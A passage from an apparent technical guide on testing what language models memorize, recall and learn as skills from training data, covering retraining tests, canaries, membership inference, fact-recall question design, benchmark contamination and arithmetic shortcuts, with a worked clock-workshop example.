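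Both studies tested only the openings of documents, where licences, site names and standard introductions are common, so neither 40 nor 74.4 per cent is an estimate for memorized text in general. A long passage from the middle of an unusual document would be less likely to have near copies elsewhere.

These results also depend on what counts as being "in" the training data. Developers often use a rule based on *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* tokens. Liu and colleagues adopted a simple version that counts a text as in the training data if it shares at least one *n*-gram with a training document. If *n* is 50, a 50-token copy with one changed word does not count, but if *n* is 5, a text can count because it shares a stock phrase. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single value of *n* works well.

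They also showed that a developer could exploit such a rule. They took three recent texts of about 1,000 characters each, made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each one, and trained existing models further on the copies. When they replaced about half of the tokens in each copy with random ones, even a model with 0.5 billion weights learned to reproduce one of the originals word for word. Almost no long run of tokens from the original survived in any copy, but together the copies contained the whole text. A developer could thus correctly claim, under an *n*-gram rule, that a text was not in the training data, even though the model had learned the text from that data.

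This required deliberately constructed data, and Liu and colleagues did not find anything similar in ordinary web text. If a model trained on an ordinary corpus recites a long, unpredictable passage, the corpus very probably contained that passage or a near copy. But the corpus may not have contained the document someone has in mind, and even if it did, deleting that document may not stop the recitation.

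### Cheaper substitutes

Few testers can train hundreds of models. Ghosh and colleagues note that an extraction test needs only the model and the text, whereas the counterfactual test also needs the training data and a lot of computing power. Several methods need less computing power because they train fewer models and rely on assumptions in place of the rest.

**A single pair of models.** Suppose a researcher splits a corpus in half at random and trains one model on each half in the same way. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on reducing the memorization of private data, shows that the difference between the two models on a document is an unbiased estimate of the document's counterfactual score, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. Any one estimate is noisy because it also reflects which other documents fell into each half and the random variation between training runs. One pair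 is therefore better for estimating an average over many documents than for judging a particular one.

**Inserted test sequences.** Researchers can plant artificial text, often called canaries, in the training data and compare it with similar text they held back. They know exactly how often each canary occurs, and they can make it so unusual that no other document contains it. Bordt and Pawelczyk added short dialogues to the training data, some ending in different kinds of canary. Canaries with rare tokens left the clearest trace, and raising the number of appearances from 1 to 16 doubled the measured privacy risk. A standard test could not distinguish ordinary dialogues that appeared only once from those held back.

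This method assumes that results for canaries also apply to real text, but the last finding suggests that the method can greatly overstate the risk to an ordinary page. Running several experiments at once also requires that they not affect each other's outcomes. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked this by briefly training a partly trained model on the data from each experiment in turn and measuring the outcomes of all the others. They found no sign of interference, although this check was not suitable for the experiment on deleted sequences. Canaries must be added before training starts, so they cannot be used to test the effect of a page in a finished model's training data.

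Lesci and colleagues estimate memorization from saved copies of a single model, using a method from economics called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the model's predictions of a batch improve between the last copy saved before it trained on that batch and a later copy, then subtract the improvement on held-out text over the same period. For example, if the average loss falls by 0.10 on the batch and 0.07 on the held-out text, they attribute the remaining 0.03 to training on the batch.

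The main assumption is that, without training on the batch, the model would have improved by the same amount on the batch and the held-out text. The held-out text may be harder overall, as long as the trend is the same. The method also assumes that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it. It applies to one actual model and needs no retraining, but it gives only an average for a group of documents. In the Pythia study, each group contained all the text used in training between two saved copies of the model. This was about a million sequences, of which the researchers sampled 100. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had lost much of what they had memorized early on, and they retained the last groups best.

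In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given document was in its training data. The strongest attacks use almost the same design as Zhang and colleagues. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of data, records the document's loss under the models that trained on it and those that didn't, and checks which group the target model's loss resembles more.

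In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, to test how well an attack can tell whether a document was in a model's training data. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack ranks a random training document above a random outside one. Guessing gives 0.5. For models trained for one epoch on the recommended amount of data for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and larger models were not consistently easier to attack. Repetition mattered more than size. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one epoch and 0.744 after two epochs on half the data.

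These attacks assume that the attacker can closely imitate the target's training and has similar data. Without reference models, attacks often do no better than guessing. Some studies have reported an AUC of about 0.8 for such attacks, but they compared training documents with text written after the model's training, so the attacks may have detected the difference in date. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a document was absent. A successful attack shows that the document left a detectable trace, but not that anyone can extract the text. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well the attack worked on a text and whether they could extract it.

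An **influence function** estimates, without retraining, how a model's weights would change if its developer removed one document from the training data. It combines the gradient, which is the direction in which the document pushes the weights, with the curvature of the loss around the final weights. Researchers have used influence functions to trace where models learn to reason. According to Lesci and colleagues, the mathematics is reliable only if the loss has a single lowest point, curves upwards in every direction and has stopped changing at the final weights. Language models typically meet none of these conditions, so the estimates can be badly biased. Influence functions have the advantage of giving a figure for a single document in a single model, but testers should check a sample of the figures by retraining before relying on them.

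### Testing the Tebbutt page

Suppose someone claims a model learned Joan Tebbutt's phone number from the Tebbutt Clocks page. A score for the whole page could easily fail to reflect this. If the page has 300 tokens and the number takes up 3 of them, a model that goes from always getting those 3 wrong to always getting them right raises its score for the whole page by only 0.01. The tester should therefore score the phone number separately, and count it as correct only if every digit is right.

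If no other page gives the number, models that did not train on the page will almost never produce it. If the models that did train on it get the number right 60 per cent of the time, the score for the number would be about 0.60. The paragraph on regulating a pendulum would probably score much lower, because many pages about clocks and school physics contain similar sentences.

If a hundred business directories had copied the number, the score would be nearly zero, because a model trained on a random 25 per cent of the corpus without the original page would still train on about 25 of the directories. To test whether the model learned the number from its corpus at all, the tester would have to remove the page and all the directories together. A search for the exact string "01632 960417" might miss some of them, since a directory could print the number as "(01632) 960 417".

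People outside the developer probably can't do any of this retraining for a large model that is already in use. Their best evidence may be an extraction test on the phone number, combined with a thorough search of the corpus if it is public. If the model outputs the number, which it could hardly guess, and the search finds it only on the Tebbutt page, the model almost certainly learned it there.

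## Testing whether a model can recall a fact

Extraction and retraining tests measure how well a model predicts a text. In a recall test, the tester asks a closed-book question that shares little wording with the source and compares the answer with the fact. Most of the effort goes into checking whether a right answer came from recalling the fact, and then whether a wrong answer means the model can't recall it.

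### Writing the questions

A test question should have one correct answer and should not give that answer away. Calderon and colleagues built their test from Wikipedia and asked about each fact in both directions. The question "At which event did the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiere?" has one answer, the 18th Rome Film Festival. Several films premiered at that festival, so the reversed question, which asks for the film, must also name the director. The researchers used a language model with web search to look for ambiguous questions, and discarded a fact if any of its questions failed. Of 5,000 candidate facts, 2,150 passed this and other checks.

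The question used to test recall should not appear in the training corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a model that can say where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned it from a biography, or may have memorized the answer to that very question. Searching the corpus for the question can't rule out memorization, because the same question could appear in French or in broken English. Testing with invented facts avoids the problem, but requires training a model on them.

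Testers also need a rule for marking answers. Allen-Zhu and Li accepted only exact matches. Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times and had a language model mark the answers. They counted a question as answered if more than half of the answers that could be marked were right. A different model, marking a sample of 4,160 answers, agreed with the first on 98.2 per cent of them.

### Control questions and false positives

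A right answer is evidence of recall only if the model would probably have got it wrong without the source. To check this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each of their 7,500 questions about invented events twice, once without the relevant document and once with it in the prompt. If GPT-4o could answer without the document, the answer was too easy to guess, and if it failed even with the document, the question was probably unclear. After the researchers removed duplicates and every question GPT-4o could answer without the document, 3,036 remained. Where possible, testers should also ask the model being tested the questions before it trains on the source.

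Guessing works best when there are few possible answers or one very common one. Allen-Zhu and Li asked models where invented people worked, and a model could often be right by guessing New York, where many of the companies were based. The people's birth dates were much harder to guess because there were 67,200 possible dates.

A model can also infer the answer from the question and from other things it has learned. Calderon and colleagues give the example of Oasis's first concert, which was at the Boardwalk club. A model that had not stored this fact might still infer it from knowing that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club known for new bands. Such inference is more likely if the model reasons at length before it answers. With reasoning, GPT-5 mini answered questions on 3.2 per cent of the facts without any other sign that it had stored them. For GPT-5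 and GPT-5.2, the figure was about 1 per cent.

A model hallucinates when it confidently states something false or invented. A model that lacks a fact often gives a specific answer anyway, and some of these answers happen to be true. Repeating the question exposes invented answers that change, but misses those that stay the same. Asking the same question about made-up people or places is a useful control, because it shows how often the model gives a specific answer when it has nothing to recall.

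If a model would answer a share *g* of the questions correctly without the source, and it actually answers a share *a*, a simple estimate of the share of facts it has learned is

k = (a − g) / (1 − g).

If *g* is 25 per cent and *a* is 40 per cent, *k* is 20 per cent. The formula assumes that training on the source improves the answers only by teaching the model these particular facts, which is not always true.

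### Free answers and multiple choice

Models can often recognize a fact that they cannot produce. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored when asked in the same direction as the source, and 74 per cent when asked in reverse. The disadvantage of reversed questions disappeared when the researchers offered four possible answers. In this format, nine of the 13 models they tested did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions.

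In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, with each fact worded in ten ways. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they learned to state it. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. A model that correctly answers "Is this the cure?" can therefore still fail to answer "What is the cure?"

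However, a "yes" is weak evidence by itself. Davidson and colleagues also continued training the models with a new answer for each fact. The models then stated only the new answer, but said "yes" to both the old and new answers when asked to confirm them. Yes-or-no tests therefore need false versions of each fact as well as true ones.

Multiple-choice tests depend on good wrong options. Kirchenbauer and colleagues took theirs automatically from the answers to other questions, and some did not fit the question. One question asks who left instructions for building a steeple, and only one of the four options is a person. The option "Western and Eastern" appeared in nearly a third of the questions. The larger models beat chance before training on any of the invented documents, probably because they could eliminate such options. Some other questions had two options with almost the same meaning,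 which would have lowered scores.

### Invented events in FictionalQA

To build the FictionalQA dataset, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 short premises about invented events and expand each into a fact sheet, a structured list of people, places, dates and causes. GPT-4o then wrote 15 documents about each event, in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. The researchers continued training Llama and Gemma base models with up to 8 billion weights on a mixture of about 5 per cent invented text and 95 per cent ordinary web text. When they tried 50 or 100 per cent invented text, the models seemed only to memorize it verbatim.

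The models trained on the documents or the fact sheets, but never on the questions. Training on documents raised accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, especially in larger models, whereas training on web text alone did not. The researchers measured this over about 500 training steps, before the strongest models had memorized the endings of all the documents. Accuracy rose most with varied documents about every event, less when the documents covered only two-thirds of the events, and least with the fact sheets, although the models learned to predict the fact sheets almost perfectly.

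The comparison is confounded, so it doesn't establish that a plain list of facts is a poor way to teach a model. The models trained on only 66 fact sheets, compared with about 1,000 documents for the same share of events. Invented text always made up about 5 per cent of each batch, or six sequences out of 128, so the models went through all the fact sheets roughly every ten steps but needed more than 150 steps to go through the documents. The fact sheets were therefore repeated far more often, and they were also less varied. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

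The researchers also compared questions about the events that a model had trained on with questions about the events they had withheld. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Questions about | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents (1,984 questions) | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Withheld events (1,052 questions) | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

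The formula above estimates that the model learned about 20 per cent of the facts about events in its training documents, and about 19 per cent of those about events in none of them. The gap is small enough to be chance, so most of the improvement must have come from something more general, such as the kinds of names and answers that these stories tend to contain. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suspect that documents about different events overlap more than intended, although a comparison of shared words and names did not explain which withheld questions the model got right.

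Without the withheld events, a gain of 13 points would have looked like good evidence that the model had learned the facts. A tester cannot detect this problem by asking blind questions before training, because the answers show only what the model could guess at that stage. After training, the tester should also ask about similar facts that the model never trained on.

### Variety of wording

Allen-Zhu and Li largely avoid this problem by using synthetic biographies. They invented 100,000 people and chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random, so a model that has learned the general style of the biographies still cannot work out which university a given person attended. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the biographies partly for this reason. No fact in its version can be derived from another, so the test measures recall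 separately from reasoning.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 people. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

The results depended heavily on how many ways the biographies told the same facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's follow-up, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models correctly answered an average of 9.7 per cent of the questions when each person had one biography and the sentences were always in the same order. The average rose to more than 96.6 per cent when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled. Larger models and longer training did not fix the low accuracy for people with a single biography, even though the models had memorized the text.

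To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from the model's internal activity as it processes a text. After training on varied biographies of each person, the model's representation of a person's name contained nearly all of that person's details. After training on only one biography per person, the details were spread over the other words of the text, so a question that gave only the name would fail to retrieve them.

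A model can sometimes recall a fact it has seen in only one wording. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on one biography per person and mixed in questions about half the people from the start. The models correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half. In another experiment, they gave some people ("celebrities") varied biographies, and accuracy also rose considerably for people who had only one. Whether a model can recall a fact from a single web page may therefore depend on how the rest of the corpus is written. The 9.7 per cent figure comes from an extreme case and is not a forecast for models trained on the web.

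### Different names for the same thing

Questions about the same fact can also use different names for the same thing. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, using a dataset called RedirectQA. Wikipedia redirects readers from alternative names to the main article, for example from "NYT" to "The New York Times". They used these redirects to make 15,888 pairs of questions about 14,672 facts. Both questions in a pair ask for the same fact, but one uses the article's title and the other an alternative name.

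In a pilot study with 14,489 pairs from a different set of questions, Pythia 12B answered correctly under one name and wrongly under the other in 23.7 per cent of the pairs. In most of these, it was right under the article's title and wrong under the alternative name. The counts imply that Pythia answered 7,106 questions correctly when they used the title, and that it failed on about 40 per cent of these when they used the alternative name. In one example of the opposite, Pythia wrongly gave baseball as the sport of José García Castro, but correctly gave soccer when the question called him Pepillo II.

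All 13 models in the main study were inconsistent to some degree. Changes in spelling, accents or punctuation had the smallest effect, and common errors such as misspellings usually had a somewhat larger one. Aliases and abbreviations had the largest effect, and initials were especially difficult. The only proprietary model in the study was GPT-4o mini, from 2024, so the results do not show how large the effect is in the strongest current models.

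Some of these failures may occur because the model has not learned the name used in the question. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia 12B whether two names referred to the same thing, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and false pairs, was only 52 per cent. A model that does not connect "NYT" with *The New York Times* could have learned many facts about the newspaper and still fail every question that uses the abbreviation.

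Rewording the rest of the question seems to matter less. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions worded much like Wikipedia with more conversational versions, and found no significant difference in any. But the tests compared overall success rates, so a model could still have recalled some facts only with the Wikipedia-like wording and others only with the conversational wording.

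### How often the corpus mentions a fact

The standard work on frequency is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal and colleagues (2023). According to Nishida and colleagues, the researchers took questions from two public collections and used software to count how often the training corpus mentioned the people and things in them. Models were less likely to answer correctly when mentions were rare. Later studies found a similar pattern with Wikipedia page views, and showed that the frequency of the relation being asked about, such as a person's place of birth, also matters.

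Nishida and colleagues then counted total mentions of a person separately from mentions under a particular name. For Pythia 12B, the correlation with accuracy was 0.218 for total mentions and 0.183 for mentions under the name used in the question. When the question used the article's title, total mentions still predicted accuracy after the researchers controlled for the title's frequency, but the title's frequency did not predict accuracy after they controlled for total mentions. This suggests that text about a person under one name can help a model answer questions that use another. However, even total mentions account for less than 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy, so frequency is a poor guide to whether a model can recall any one fact.

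Davidson and colleagues looked for the effect of coverage in much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, assuming that the web covers share prices most and lottery numbers least. With little coverage, the models could neither state nor confirm the facts. With more coverage, they could confirm them but not state them, and with the most, they could do both. They could not do both for lottery numbers from any year.

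Calderon and colleagues suggest instead that the strongest models have difficulty with rare facts because they often fail to retrieve them, even though they store most of them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used, and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3 per cent of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages, against 84.6 per cent of those from the most-visited.

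### Failed recall and missing knowledge

A wrong answer can therefore mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but the question did not bring it out. To tell these apart, Calderon and colleagues checked whether each model could supply the fact in its original Wikipedia passage, either by continuing the text or by answering a question about what came next. For five of the models, the results were:

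| Model | Neither encoded nor recalled | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with reasoning | Recalled without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8% | 17.6% | 17.9% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The remaining 1 per cent or less consists of facts that a model could give with reasoning but did not seem to have encoded. When the large models fail to give a fact, they have mostly encoded it but fail to recall it. For GPT-5, failed recall accounts for about 88 per cent of the facts it could not give without reasoning, and about 75 per cent of those it could not give even with reasoning. For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, failed recall accounts for only about 13 per cent of failures with reasoning, because the model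 lacks most of the facts it fails to give.

These shares depend on scoring rules that were stricter for recall than for encoding. A fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded at one or both of two tasks, but it counted as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly without the passage. In the larger models, 40 to 50 per cent of the failures involved only the reversed questions, so a test without those questions would find a smaller share of failed recall. The Wikipedia passages, about 100 words long, may also have helped the models guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that the passage did not make obvious.

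Reasoning helped mainly with facts that a model had already encoded. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but no more than 20 per cent of the facts they had not encoded. Testing with reasoning switched off may therefore miss much of what a model can recall, but if reasoning is left on, testers have to allow for the model inferring more of its answers.

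### Testing the Tebbutt page

To test whether a model learned from the Tebbutt Clocks page that the workshop opened in 1968, a tester could ask for the date using the workshop's name ("In what year did Tebbutt Clocks open?") and using its owner's name ("When did Joan Tebbutt set up on her own as a clockmaker?"). A reversed question, such as "Which workshop opened in 1968?", would not work well because many workshops opened that year, and the most obvious way to single this one out, naming its owner, would give away most of the answer.

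The tester should first put the page in the prompt and check that the model answers 1968. If it does not, the question is probably at fault. The tester should then measure how often the model would give that year anyway, by asking the same questions about 200 invented workshops with equally plausible names and owners. Suppose the model gives 1968 for four of them, or 2 per cent, and in all eight answers about Tebbutt Clocks. The eight answers are hardly stronger evidence than one, because a model that is guessing could repeat the same guess every time. The chance that this guess would be 1968 is still about 2 per cent.

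That is good evidence if the tester checks only one fact, but not if they check many and report only the successes. With 1,000 workshops, they would expect about 20 correct answers by luck alone. Testing the model on similar workshops whose pages were withheld from training would show how many answers it gets right without having learned the facts.

If the tester uses multiple choice, the wrong options should be years close to 1968, because a model could reject 1790 without recalling the right year, just from the fact that Joan Tebbutt still owns the workshop. The tester should also shuffle the options and offer the same ones for the invented workshops, in case the model tends to pick 1968 for any workshop.

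Even a convincing right answer would not show that the model learned the year from this page, because it might have calculated the year from the newspaper report of the fiftieth anniversary. Finding out would require a search of the corpus or a retraining test.

A wrong answer also needs a follow-up, because the model may have memorized the sentence that gives the year without being able to use it to answer a question. This can happen when the page is the only source and gives the year in only one sentence. The tester can switch reasoning on, or prompt the model with the text of the page up to just before the year. If the model then gives 1968, and a similar model that never trained on the page does not, the first model had stored the year but failed to recall it.

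## Testing whether a model has acquired a skill

A model that can state the rule for regulating a pendulum clock may still miscalculate the adjustment for a clock someone describes. The test for a skill is a set of new problems, but a model can sometimes solve them without the skill, either because its training data contained them after all or because a cruder rule gives the same answers.

### Describing a procedure and carrying it out

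Much of the text in a training corpus describes procedures without applying them to a case. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure from its description alone. They randomly generated short Python functions that each turn one whole number into another through a series of arithmetic steps. These functions could not have been in the models' existing training data, and without further training the models got every answer wrong.

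The researchers set aside 100 functions for testing and trained the models only on their code, without any examples of results. Training on the code alone gave the models little or no ability to run the functions. It was more effective when the models had first trained on 100 other functions, with 30 worked examples of each. With both stages of training, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, reached 37 per cent accuracy on the test functions. The model apparently had to learn how code relates to results before it could learn to run a new function from its code.

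After the first stage, training on a function's code was as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples of it. Code worked better than a description in ordinary English, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Varied wording was essential, as it was for the biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's study of recall. But the programs were short and training repeated them five times, so the 37 per cent figure does not show how much a model learns from a description that appears only once in its web data.

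The models were more reliable when the code was in the prompt. As with facts, though, success in an open-book test does not show that a model learned the procedure from its training data. A correct description of a procedure is also weak evidence that the model can carry it out, or that a person relying on its advice could do so in a laboratory.

### The pendulum calculation

The time a pendulum takes to swing there and back is

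T = 2π√(L/g),

where L is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Because T varies with the square root of L, a small percentage change in length changes T by half that percentage, which is why the rule on the Tebbutt page doubles the error. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a clock that loses *s* seconds a day needs its pendulum shortened by about

2L × s / 86,400.

A 994-millimetre pendulum that loses 30 seconds a day must be shortened by about 0.69 millimetres. If the Tebbutt Clocks page gives this case as a second example, next to the clock that loses a minute a day, the tester should ask about a clock that loses 45 seconds a day. Its pendulum must be shortened by about 1.04 millimetres.

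That case is new, but it is too close to the examples. Since 45 is halfway between 30 and 60, a model could get the right answer by averaging the page's two results, without using the length of the pendulum at all. The next problem should therefore have a different pendulum. For one of 250 millimetres that loses 45 seconds a day, the likely wrong answers differ enough to show what went wrong:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
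|---|---|
| Raise the bob 0.26 mm | Correct |
| Raise it 0.13 mm | The model did not double the error |
| Raise it 1.04 mm | The model used the page's pendulum length |
| Raise it 1.4 mm | The model copied the page's first example |
| Lower it 0.26 mm | The model confused losing with gaining |

A clock error too large for the doubling rule to be accurate can show which procedure the model has learned. For a 994-millimetre pendulum that loses two hours a day, the rule gives a correction of 166 millimetres, whereas the square-root law gives 159. A model that answers 159 is using the square-root law rather than the written rule.

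### Building the test

The tester should generate the problems with a program that draws the lengths and errors at random from a range chosen in advance. If a model solves 40 out of 40, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it would solve at least about 93 per cent of problems from that range. The result doesn't extend to clock problems outside the range.

A model may depend on features of the examples other than the numbers, so the tester should also switch between longcase and mantel clocks, millimetres and inches, seconds a day and minutes a week, and clocks that gain time and clocks that lose it. The tester should also add details that don't matter, such as the price of the clock.

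The numbers in a test must cover the whole range, because a test that uses only common ones can miss a weakness. Cook and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ciphers that shift each letter a set number of places along the alphabet. When the worked examples favoured certain shifts, as web text favours a shift of 13, the model's accuracy varied with the shift. Training on the cipher's code instead gave more even results, and training on both gave the best results.

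Before using test problems, the tester should search the training data for them, including versions with different wording or units. A problem with randomly chosen numbers is unlikely to appear there by chance, but a problem that a person wrote may well have a published solution.

Scoring the intermediate steps gives more information than scoring only the final answer. For a pendulum clock that loses time, the steps are to express the daily loss as a fraction of a day, double it, multiply by the pendulum's length, and decide whether to shorten or lengthen the pendulum. A model that makes two mistakes that cancel out, or gives the right number after steps that do not lead to it, would pass a test that scores only answers but would probably fail on another clock.

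Finally, the tester should set the same problems to a model that did not train on the material. If a model trained without any pages on clocks solves 90 per cent of problems about regulating a clock, and one trained with them solves 92, the clock pages added very little. Cook and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing their functions, so that the score without training was zero. For a finished commercial model, there is usually no comparison model, so the tester can establish that it has the skill but not which part of its training data the skill came from.

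### Leaked test items

If the test problems and their solutions are in the training data, a high score may reflect memory. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether models can repair real software faults, which come from public code that many AI developers use to train models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that, for certain tasks, every frontier model tested could reproduce either the original programmer's repair or verbatim details of the problem statement.

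OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had trained on. Some of the automatic tests check for things that the problem statement does not mention, so a model that has learned the original fix has information that a competent programmer would lack. Neither passing nor failing such a task is therefore good evidence of how skilled a model is. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

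If an extraction test shows that a model can recite the solution to a problem, the tester should discard the problem. But a model that can't recite the solution may still have learned from it, and the usual search of the training data for long runs of shared tokens misses solutions that are worded differently.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the whole post-training dataset of Olmo 3, an open model, for items that mean the same as a benchmark question but share little of its wording. They then trained models further on such duplicates, some from the dataset and some they made themselves. Scores rose on the same benchmark, even on questions with no duplicate in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. Training on non-duplicate items on similar topics did not produce this gain. At realistic rates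 of contamination, reworded duplicates could raise scores on the held-out questions about as much as exact copies, or more.

This weakens the common safeguard of testing on a held-out part of a benchmark. The models had learned something that carried over to new questions, but only to ones of the same kind. To find out whether a model can regulate clocks, a tester should therefore use a second set of problems, written by other people in another format.

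### Rules of thumb in arithmetic

Addition is useful for detecting false signs of skill because testers can make endless new problems and know every answer. People add from right to left, carrying a one when a column comes to ten or more. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to produce the first digit before the later ones, even though a carry from those columns may change it.

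Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models use a rule of thumb to add numbers. To choose each digit of the answer, the model looks only one column to the right. For 147 + 293, the middle digits add up to 13, so there must be a carry and the answer begins with 4. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the last column. The model doesn't look that far ahead, so it has to guess between 3 and 4 for the first digit.

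With two numbers, the rule rarely requires a guess. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that it would give the right first digit 97.4 per cent of the time. Without an example in the prompt, Gemma-7B achieved 97.1 per cent and Mistral-7B 94.6 per cent. The close match is less impressive because the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, a sum of 9 comes up one time in ten, and the rule would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

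The stronger evidence comes from problems chosen to separate the one-column lookahead rule from real addition. In sets of 100 problems each, the two models did well wherever one column of lookahead was enough and had trouble with the first digit where the middle digits added up to 9. Accuracy also fell steeply as the sums included more numbers. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and the rule has to guess for 9 of the 37 possible column sums, compared with 1 of 19 for two numbers. A tester who used only random pairs of numbers would have seen high accuracy on the first digit and could have concluded that the models had learned to add.

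Other researchers have looked inside models to see how they add, and have reached different conclusions. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that a small share of the units in Llama3-8B, about 200 per layer, account for most of its arithmetic. Most of these units respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes all the answers in that range more likely. Together, many such units make the right answer the most likely one. The researchers conclude that the model uses neither a general algorithm nor memorized sums.

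By contrast, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) concludes that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by combining the positions of the two numbers, which would be a general method. Under either account, a model that can explain long addition may not use it when it adds. Nikankin and colleagues tested only numbers that the model reads as single tokens, up to 1,000 in Llama3-8B. A collection of narrow rules could cover that range and fail beyond it.

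Stronger models make similar mistakes on longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on adding two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems for each length. The models were told to write only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake explain 87.9 per cent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 per cent of those by GPT-5 and 92.4 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model either shifts one number sideways before adding or gets a carry wrong where a column comes to exactly 9 or 10. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

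The carry mistakes look more like occasional slips than evidence of a missing procedure. They fit a simple model in which each close column has a carry mistake independently with probability *p*, so the probability of no carry mistakes in a sum with *n* close columns is (1 − p)^n. With random digits, about one column in five is close. If *p* were 2 per cent, 92 per cent of 20-digit sums would have no carry mistakes, compared with 68 per cent of 100-digit sums, even though the model was equally reliable at every step. Accuracy that declines with length can therefore come from a sound procedure with occasional errors, while failure on one kind of problem at every length suggests that the procedure is faulty.

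Results can also depend on features unrelated to the skill. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, since it usually wrote a short program to do the sum. Such tools should be allowed when testing what a product can do, but not when testing what the model itself has learned.

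### Tracing a skill to its documents

Even a well-made test doesn't show where a skill came from. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues studied this with influence functions instead of retraining. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the models' pretraining data.

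The researchers gave a 7B model and a 35B model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones each. Both models calculated the slope of a line between two points. The 7B model also did two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the 35B model solved linear equations. The researchers chose types of problems that each model got right at least 80 per cent of the time. They then estimated how much each document raised or lowered the log-probability of the model's whole answer, including its working.

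A document that teaches a procedure should help with every question that needs that procedure, whatever numbers the question uses. The researchers therefore calculated, for pairs of questions, how closely the influence scores of all 5 million documents on one question agreed with their scores on the other. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

| Pair of questions | Average correlation |
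|---|---|
| Two slope questions, 7B model | 0.32 |
| A slope question and one that already states the slope, 7B model | 0.05 |
| Two linear equations, 35B model | 0.16 |
| Two factual questions, 7B model | 0.06 |
| Two factual questions, 35B model | 0.03 |

The question that already states the slope is a control because it resembles the others but needs no calculation. Its low correlation suggests that similar wording does not explain the result for slopes. Similar wording and layout may explain most of the result for linear equations. Only 34 of the 190 pairs of equations correlated more strongly than any equation did with an unrelated question, compared with 138 of 190 pairs for slope questions in the same model. Layout also affected the slope questions, and the highest correlations mostly occurred when both the procedure and the layout of the working matched.

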